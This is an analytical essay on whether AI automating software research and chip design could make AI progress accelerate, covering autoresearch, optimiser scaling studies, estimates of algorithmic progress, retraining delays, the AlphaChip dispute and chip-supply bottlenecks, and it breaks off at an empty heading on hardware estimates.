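Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, automated the first stage of pretraining research with a system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for at most five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

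The agent worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied the agent's changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long that model had to train to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. If all 20 changes contributed equally, each cut the time by about 0.6%.

According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent found flaws that Karpathy had missed in code he had already tuned well. For example, a missing multiplier had left the model's attention too spread out, and several optimiser settings were poor. Garry's List reports that in a separate run on a machine with eight H100 chips, the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments.

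The transfer to a deeper model is useful evidence, because with 700 attempts some edits would probably look good on the first model by luck. But the deeper model was still tiny by current standards, and nobody ran a controlled study.

Even a real reduction in loss may not make a model more useful. Interconnects points to a long-standing gap between models with higher measured accuracy and models that people find more productive. It also says that AutoML, an earlier field that tried to find network designs and settings automatically, drew great excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed how the Interconnects author worked. Coding agents can make a wider range of changes than AutoML systems could, but a loop that rewards only lower loss still doesn't measure whether the resulting model is a better researcher.

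### Whether small gains survive in large models

An improvement found on a small model can shrink or disappear on a large one. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

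Wen and colleagues found that claimed gains shrank similarly in pretraining. They compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice, by working out how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same training loss. Earlier studies had often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, but many had used a badly tuned version of AdamW. Changing a single setting in one popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

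After careful tuning, the best alternative was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with about 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, so the saving in data fell from 29% to 9%. At the larger size, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%, and those trained with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 67.0%.

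Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, though they tested no models above 1.2 billion. Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train the much larger Kimi K2, so at least one developer considered it worth using at that scale.

They also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, so a comparison that stops early may pick the wrong one. An agent that judges changes after five minutes runs the same risk.

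### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern for some of the most important advances in language models. It compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more training.

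A formula shows how a gain can depend on scale. Let f(C) be the number of times less computing power a new algorithm needs to match what the old one achieves with an amount C. Suppose the old algorithm's loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new one's in proportion to C^(−b), leaving aside the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Then

f(C) = k · C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with computing power. If a and b are equal, the gain stays the same, and if b is smaller, it shrinks. With invented values of 0.06 for a and 0.08 for b, f grows as C^0.25, so a 10,000-fold increase in computing power makes the gain ten times as large.

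Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller changes they tested helped by about the same factor at every size. These included refinements to the transformer since 2017 and the move from a simpler optimiser to Adam, on which AdamW is based. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

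The compounding formula used earlier doesn't account for this overlap, because it assumes that each gain multiplies the last in full. The overlap also means that a laboratory can't add up the results of hundreds of separate experiments to predict how well its next model will perform. It has to test the changes together, as Karpathy did.

Small experiments can also miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could lower performance at small scale and still be better at large scale. An agent that keeps only what helps a small model would discard such an algorithm. The changes autoresearch found were mostly corrections to settings and small design choices. These resemble the refinements whose benefits didn't grow with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

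Cunningham and colleagues consider what this could mean for automated research. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. In an extreme alternative, it is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 in both models. Raising A to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 in the usual model but leaves it at 10,000 in the alternative, where a laboratory would need more chips to benefit from the better algorithms.

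They give another possible reason why past gains favoured large models. Developers expected to have more computing power each year, so they may have looked for algorithms that would use it well. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers could look for a different kind of improvement. How much they would find can't be determined from the historical record, because computing power grew throughout it.

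### How fast algorithms improve each year

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of algorithms for training language models doubled every eight months, a 2.83-fold gain each year. They put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, or about 2.1-fold a year. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than the annual rates of 2.83 and 2.1 suggest.

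Ho and colleagues looked at hundreds of past models and credited algorithms with the improvement that extra computing power didn't explain. Computing power and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate roughly tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues instead combined the effects of known innovations. At the scale of 2023 training runs, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 to the other changes they counted. Better data and many small innovations could explain some of the difference from the higher estimate. They also extrapolated a long way from their scaling experiments, in which the transformers had at most 29 million weights, so a small error in the measured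 trend could greatly change the result for a leading model.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The algorithm stays the same throughout the series, and only the computing power increases. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

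Algorithmic progress looks much slower at small scale. For models trained with 10^16 operations, roughly a million times fewer than a large model took in 2023, algorithmic gains over the decade may have been only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hardware improved about 32-fold over ten years.

These estimates count operations, so they leave out the speedup from AlphaEvolve's kernel, which performs the same multiplication in less time. They also leave out the gain from reasoning models, which one estimate equates to a tenfold increase in pretraining computing power. An estimate of all software progress can therefore be much higher than an estimate for pretraining alone.

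Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress also depends on the choice of estimate, since it assumes a threefold yearly gain. With a 2.1-fold gain and the same growth in research effort, the threshold rises to about 23%. The two rates cover different periods, so this only shows how sensitive the threshold is to the estimate.

### What retraining does to the loop

Better algorithms can also shorten the training run. Tom Davidson of Forethought accounted for this when he worked out how much retraining would slow a loop in which AI does all the research.

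He first assumes that every software improvement takes effect at once. As a rough median, he estimates that software must double in efficiency five times before its progress becomes twice as fast. It takes several doublings because improvements become harder to find. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

Suppose a laboratory spends nine months finding better algorithms and then three months training a model with them. After five doublings, the research takes four and a half months. Training still takes three, because the laboratory has used the better algorithms to make its models more capable rather than to shorten training. The full cycle has fallen from 12 months to 7.5; it would have fallen to 6 if training time had also halved.

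The laboratory uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half as much computing, which takes 1.5 months on the same chips. Both steps are now twice as fast, so the cycle takes six months. Retraining has raised the number of doublings needed from five to six, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling had been enough without retraining, the laboratory would need two.

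Davidson also built a spreadsheet version, which gives a much larger delay. It starts just after a 100-day run has produced an AI that can do all AI research. From then on, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continuous retraining. Davidson compares this with a scenario in which all the computing power goes to research and improvements take effect immediately.

The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the spreadsheet. Davidson expects real progress to reach some other limit first. The left column gives the number of software doublings needed, without retraining, for progress to become twice as fast.

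| Doublings needed | No retraining | 100-day initial run | 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With three doublings, the time increases from 5 months to 16. By the simpler model's reasoning, three doublings should become four, which is a delay of about a third.

Davidson attributes the difference to whether training runs have become shorter before the loop starts. In the simpler model, they get shorter as research speeds up, so they are already short when progress becomes very fast. In the spreadsheet, software progress suddenly becomes about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but the last training run still took 100 days. New algorithms have little effect at first because most of the AI model's training used the old ones. After 60 days, its total effective training has grown by only 60%.

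Splitting computing power probably accounts for some of the difference too. Research gets half as much computing power in the retraining version, which by itself would double the time from 5 months to 10, the same as the result with a 30-day initial run. With short runs, most of the remaining delay may therefore come from this split, which the simpler model leaves out.

Which version fits better depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. If it happens gradually, laboratories have time to shorten their training runs. To go from 100 days to 30 without losing capability, a laboratory needs algorithms about 3.3 times as efficient. At a threefold yearly gain, that takes about 13 months of progress, and the resulting model is no better than the one it replaces. A laboratory competing with others might prefer to use that progress to train a more capable model. At the spreadsheet's assumed rate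 of about one doubling a month, the same reduction takes less than two months of progress, which would be easier to give up.

Shorter runs also depend on chips working well in parallel. Davidson assumes that a laboratory can shorten a run by the same proportion as it cuts the computing. If it can't, retraining could slow the loop much more than it does in either version.

Improvements that need no retraining would reduce the delay. Better scaffolds, some kinds of post-training and cheaper ways of running a model could help AI researchers while the next model is still in training. The spreadsheet's "no retraining" column treats all progress this way, whereas the retraining version leaves such gains out. A real laboratory would make both kinds of improvement, so its delay would probably be smaller than the jump from 5 months to 16.

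In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a later model to estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their broad conclusion, that progress could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, also held in a version of the model where laboratories spend some of their software gains on shorter training runs. They don't put much faith in the specific numbers, which rest partly on guesswork. Their simulations keep computing power constant, so any speedup from new chips would be extra.

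## Chips and chip factories: loops of years

AI could also give laboratories more computing power by helping engineers design better chips, or by helping companies build more factories and machines to make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as separate loops. The chip design loop is faster because existing factories can often start making a new design without delay.

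### From a design to a working data centre

Companies rarely publish a full schedule for an AI chip, so the durations below are invented. The first four steps take 16 months, within the six months to two years that the chip designer Anna Goldie gives for design work in Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip's main parts will do | 4 |
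| Logic design | They write code that describes the circuits | 4 |
| Verification | They test that code for mistakes in simulation | 6 |
| Layout | They decide where the components and wires go | 2 |
| First manufacture | They send the layout to a factory (the "tape-out"), which makes samples | 4 |
| Sample testing | They test the samples and correct any faults | 3 |
| Volume manufacture | The factory makes the chip in quantity | 4 |
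| Packaging | A plant joins the chip to its memory and tests the result | 1 |
| Installation | Staff install the chips in a data centre | 2 |

These steps add up to 30 months. The full loop takes longer because a laboratory has to train a model on the new chips before that model can help design the next generation.

If AI cut the layout step from two months to one day, it would shorten the cycle of about 913 days by 60 days, or 6.6%. With an R of 1.5, Burtsev's limit on the growth rate of a head start would rise only from 0.162 to 0.174 a year. The saving could be smaller because engineers often work on several steps at once. If verification runs alongside layout and finishes on the same day, speeding up layout alone doesn't shorten the cycle.

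Goldie now runs Ricursive Intelligence, a company she founded with Azalia Mirhoseini to use AI for chip design, and she talks of designing a whole chip in a week. In the invented schedule, a one-week design phase would cut the cycle from 30 months to just over 14. Nearly all the remaining time would be spent making, testing and installing chips.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Goldie and Mirhoseini previously helped create AlphaChip, a Google system that does part of the layout step by placing *macros*, which are large components such as blocks of memory. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. AlphaChip starts with a blank grid and places one component at a time. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the quality of the finished layout, and practises on blocks from older chips before working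 on a new one.

Measuring a layout's true quality requires routing all the wires, which takes too long to do after every attempt. AlphaChip therefore learns from a quick estimate, where a lower score is better. With the settings used in the main independent test, the estimate was

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are.

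Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip produces chip layouts in hours instead of the weeks or months people need. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium. Google uses TPUs, its own AI chips, for its Gemini models. AI has therefore helped design the chips that run later AI, although better Gemini models don't make AlphaChip better at layout.

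Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* says Google's original 2021 paper left out important steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023 and found no general advantage. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested the method on outdated chip technology.

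The group then repeated the test in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, later revised). They started from the trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in newer technology. The results below are for one of their larger designs, a processor called BlackParrot. Lower numbers are better in every column. The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive across the chip.

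| Method | AlphaChip's cost estimate | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Timing shortfall (ns) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.970 | 100 | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 87 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 70 | 356 | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 78 | 322 | under 12 hours |

Simulated annealing, a decades-old method, makes random changes and becomes less likely to accept harmful ones as it runs. Its layout had the best cost estimate and the worst timing, while the human layout had the worst estimate and the best timing. On this design, a system that learned to lower the estimate could easily have made the chip worse.

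BlackParrot's layout used old 45-nanometre technology, which was one of Google's objections. But the commercial software also produced the shortest wires in the newer technologies. AlphaChip did, however, achieve better timing than simulated annealing in six of nine cases.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is a comparison of layouts for 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google says its software licences forbid it to publish such comparisons in full. Communications of the ACM asked Google for AlphaChip's benchmark results but did not get them.

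Both sides have commercial interests. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini now have their own company. Both sets of results could be right if AlphaChip works well on Google's blocks, after training on similar ones, but has no advantage on public designs. Google's growing use of AlphaChip makes it plausible that it works well on Google's blocks. Neither side has shown how much sooner a TPU reached a data centre because of AlphaChip, and the 20-minute commercial run suggests that it may save little time over existing software.

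### Verification and logic design

Verification takes longer than layout, so speeding it up could save more time. *AgentDV* (2026) calls it a major bottleneck that still needs a lot of manual work. In Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026), the software company Cadence says its agents cut a typical five-week verification loop at Nvidia to less than a day. The invented schedule has room for about five such loops. If each took one day, the cycle would be 5.6 months, or 19%, shorter. But if the faster tests missed a mistake and the factory had to make new samples, that would add at least four months.

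Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) warns that all the speedups claimed for these products come from the companies selling them or from their customers, who often measure different things. One customer, Nvidia, also supplied the AI models for Cadence's product, so it isn't independent.

AI can already design a simple processor from start to finish. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gave an agent 219 words of requirements. In twelve hours, without human help, the agent designed several versions of a processor and produced layouts ready for a factory. The processor performed roughly as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The layout measured 70 by 70 micrometres, a tiny fraction of the area of an AI chip, and the agent's output was a computer file, not a manufactured chip.

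In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set goals and approved the work, while agents wrote and tested the circuits. The agents proposed 29 designs and simulated 27. They prepared six for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and measured two on the hardware. An FPGA lets agents test a design on real hardware without waiting months for a factory, but it runs the design more slowly than a chip made for the purpose.

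### Why new chips can appear every year

Google sent the design of its TPU v5e to the factory in August 2020, the v5p in September 2021 and Trillium in October 2022, so it finished the designs 13 months apart. Trillium was still Google's latest public TPU in November 2024, 25 months after its design went to the factory.

The cycles overlap, as they do for AI models. If a company starts a new chip every 13 months and each takes 30 months to develop, it has two or three in development at a time. The first chip is ready in month 30, so the earliest one it could help develop from the beginning is the fourth, which starts in month 39.

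### What a better chip adds

A better chip can speed up training, experiments and everyday use of every model that runs on it, while a faster training kernel, like the one AlphaEvolve improved, speeds up one calculation. The chip can also stay useful through several generations of models, as long as developers adapt their software to it.

The gain arrives gradually because a laboratory can't replace all its chips at once. If a share p of its chips are new and each does k times as much work as an old one, total computing power is multiplied by

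1 − p + pk

Replacing a quarter of the chips with ones twice as fast adds 25% to total computing power. The gain usually lasts for the life of the hardware, though a laboratory short of electricity might retire working chips early to make room for more efficient ones.

People interviewed in a study cited by Forethought thought that an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as people might multiply computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 over a year, making hardware progress two to four times as fast. A perfect design might multiply it by 10 to 100 or more. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, and the one-year figure leaves little time for manufacture. In the invented schedule, even an instant design would take 14 months to reach a data centre.

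### Building more factories

To increase production, a company needs a site, outside approvals and a building. It then has to install the machines and raise output while engineers reduce the share of faulty chips. An invented five-year schedule might allow one year for the site, two for construction, one for equipment and one for the ramp-up. AI that found the causes of faults twice as quickly might halve the ramp-up, but that would shorten the schedule by only 10%. Faster construction would need better building methods or capable robots. If the factory needs more machines than suppliers can make, the suppliers have to expand too.

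Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix expects a new $13 billion plant to start operating only in 2030. The company expects demand for memory to exceed supply until then, and has already signed contracts for more than half its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. *Cursa pentru inteligență artificială golește fabricile de cipuri* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all its 2027 capacity for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects the shortage to last until at least 2028.

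The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group is slightly more optimistic. He expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027, with supply unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). All three companies benefit from high prices, so they have reason to talk up the shortage. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of later overcapacity, which gives manufacturers a reason not to build too much.

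Nvidia and other chip companies are also short of factory capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer (Chen, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, July 2026). Packaging capacity is especially tight. Goldman Sachs estimates that TSMC can package about 106,000 wafers (the discs on which factories make chips) a month in 2026, rising to 227,500 in 2027 and 290,000 in 2028. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) also gives other analysts' estimates of more than 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027.

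More packaging capacity won't necessarily bring a proportional increase in finished chips, because the chips also have to be tested. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that the next, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Waiting times for new equipment, previously three to six months, have grown to as much as eight.

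Electricity can limit computing even when chips are plentiful. If each chip uses one kilowatt, including cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre can run 100,000 of them. Another 100,000 chips would add nothing until the site had more power, but replacing the old chips with ones that did twice the work per watt would double its output. Goldie makes a similar case for better designs. She expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years and doesn't think companies should try to meet it by building 10,000 times as many data centres.

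### Whether slow loops could keep progress accelerating

Forethought argues that AI progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone were too weak to sustain it. It describes three kinds of intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the relevant work. The first relies on software alone, and the second on software and chip technology. The third, a "full-stack" explosion, also relies on chip production, with AI doing the physical work as well.

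Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. Forethought estimates the chance of this at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, each taken by itself. The estimate rises to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and to about 90% for all three together.

The case for chip technology rests mainly on history, in which each doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives similar figures for 1971 to 2011, when investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold (about 4.2 doublings) while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold (about 20 doublings).

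The argument for production is simpler. If robots can build factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles.

The slower loops also have a lot of room to grow. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could multiply effective computing power by 10^12 before reaching physical limits. Better chip technology could multiply it by another 10^6, and more production, using energy captured on Earth, by another 10^5. Software progress might therefore slow after a 1,000-fold gain, then speed up years later as the chip loops took effect. Rapid software progress might instead produce AI that shortened the chip loops before the slowdown began.

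An extension of Burtsev's equation shows what the longer delay would cost. Suppose each improvement returns 0.7 of itself through software after three months and 0.5 through better chips after 30 months. Software alone would fade, but the combined return is 1.2, so a head start grows. At very high research speeds, its growth rate λ satisfies

1 = 0.7 · e^(−0.25λ) + 0.5 · e^(−2.5λ)

This gives λ = 0.17 a year, so a head start takes about four years to double. If the whole return of 1.2 came through software, the head start would double in less than one year. In this example, the head start would fade without the return from chips, but the delay in that return keeps its growth slow.

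Past returns on hardware research may be a poor guide to future returns. The figure of five doublings covers all spending on that research, including equipment and experiments, but AI would at first supply only the thinking. Forethought accepts that this and approaching physical limits both lower the return, but still expects it to be above one. Further hardware gains may also take more effort.

The production argument depends on robots that can do almost every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. If people still had to do one essential job, doubling the robots would not double the output. 80,000 Hours notes that financial markets don't seem to expect faster economic growth and that economists remain sceptical, but argues that most objections are doubts about whether such robots will exist. Forethought's percentages assume full automation and leave out regulation and conflict, so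 the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

80,000 Hours expects an acceleration driven by chips and robots to take 5 to 20 years, during which companies would have to keep paying for new factories. It says leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power by three to four times a year and their revenue by four to five times. If revenue stopped keeping pace, the companies might have to cut their chip orders long before hardware reached a physical limit.

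## Why further gains get harder in algorithms, knowledge and hardware

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next gain usually takes more work than the last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Burtsev calls this resistance frontier hardness and writes it as σ. As an AI takes over more of the work and gets better at it, optimisation power rises. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises faster.

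### Early arguments for an explosion

Bostrom considered algorithms, content and hardware separately. He argued that algorithms would be easy to improve if developers lacked only one key insight, because finding it could take a system from well below human level to well above it. They would be hard to improve if progress needed hundreds of separate discoveries, each harder than the last.

Content is the knowledge that a system can absorb. An AI that had just learned to read well could get through whole libraries very quickly, but only once. A project running on modest computers could easily buy or rent more hardware, but one that already used much of the world's supply would have to wait for new chips. Bostrom was unsure how fast AI would go from human level to superintelligence, but Davidson and Houlden note that he found days or weeks plausible.

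In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much thinking ability grows when it is used to improve itself, which he called the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". Part of his evidence was that our ancestors' brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though a large brain uses a lot of energy. Natural selection would probably not have favoured this growth for so long if each addition had brought much less benefit than the last. Natural selection also did not get smarter as brains grew, whereas an AI could use each gain to look for the next.

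Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered this kind of argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so the leap from chimpanzees to humans may partly reflect a change in what evolution selected for. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along and pick up the easy gains on the way. This weakens the case for a sudden jump, but gradual gains could still accelerate.

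### Measuring recalcitrance

Bostrom gave recalcitrance no unit. Economists measure something close to it with the *return to research*, r, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from a standard equation for the growth of a technology:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

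Here A is the level of the technology, I is the current research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The return is r = λ/β.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

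Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The work gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only when the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

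In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. That is 2.7 times as much if r is 0.7, but only 1.6 times as much if r is 1.4. Davidson and Houlden give a formula for how long each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

In this formula, p measures how much extra thinking speeds up research. If p is 1, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed. Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions imply a p of about 0.3, because parallel researchers duplicate work and experiments also need computing power. At 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 23% faster.

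The figures below assume that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays constant.

| Return and effect of extra thinking | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to 32-fold gain | Time to 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7, p = 1 | 41 days | 100 days | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| r = 1.4, p = 1 | 25 days | 14 days | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| r = 0.7, p = 0.3 | 33 days | 43 days | 6 months | 15 months |
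| r = 1.4, p = 0.3 | 29 days | 24 days | 4.5 months | 8 months |

The two values of r soon lead to very different outcomes when p is 1, but when p is 0.3, accelerating and slowing progress look similar for the first few months. Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson compare the 32-fold gain in the first row with the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems, to which more and better chips also contributed.

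### Estimates for algorithms

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on volunteers' computers. From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55% a year, while the number of tests per day grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full equation to the data gives 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Simple division can mislead when extra effort has only a weak effect on progress, as seems to be the case here. The lower figure suggests that a self-improving chess program would slow down, although the data can't rule out a true value of 1.

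For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run figure for efficiency growth. They measured research effort by counting authors of published papers.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
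| Planning under constraints (linear programming) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 1. A field that improves quickly doesn't necessarily have a high return, because it may also be adding researchers quickly. Logic solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a higher estimated r.

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate for computer vision, but argue that it leaves out much of what software progress achieves. Post-training and entirely new abilities could each double the estimate, so Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stays fixed, because researchers have always had more computing power each year to test their ideas.

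Davidson and Houlden combine the same considerations into one estimate. They start with the computer-vision figure of 1.4, double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for post-training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because the easier discoveries will already have been made by 2030.

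Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and the middle figure depends heavily on judgement. Without the first doubling, for example, the same steps would give about 0.6. They also expect r to keep falling as software approaches its limits. In their model, an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after about a sixth of the possible doublings.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether one number is enough, because the usual equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. His model separates *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI can do per unit of computing on tasks it has taken over, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that it can do. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating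 only if the returns on both are above 1.

Tadepalli puts the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He gets the central figure by comparing growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) with growth in staff at leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold a year). He puts the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate relies on METR's time horizons and on an estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people.

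Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

Tadepalli calculated his efficiency figure by dividing two growth rates, the method that gave a return for chess almost three times too high. If his figure is too high by the same factor, the true value would be below 0.4. In computer vision, however, the method gave nearly the same answer as Erdil and colleagues' more careful analysis. Tadepalli also cites Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

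All these estimates could be too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra thinking can make up for a lack of computing power in AI research. In its main model, extra thinking largely makes up for the shortage. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of important experiments, it hardly does, and a million more AI researchers would be little use without more chips. The data were too limited to settle which model is right. Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments and training.

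The largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues found was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, but much of its value appeared only as developers trained larger models over several years. The record so far therefore doesn't fit Bostrom's picture of one missing insight. Recalcitrance in algorithms has also risen less steeply than it might have. Most central estimates of r lie between about 0.8 and 2, close enough to 1 that it is still uncertain whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Cunningham and colleagues found today's feedback too weak to meet their 15% threshold, but the result was close enough that changing one input could reverse it.

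### Estimates for hardware

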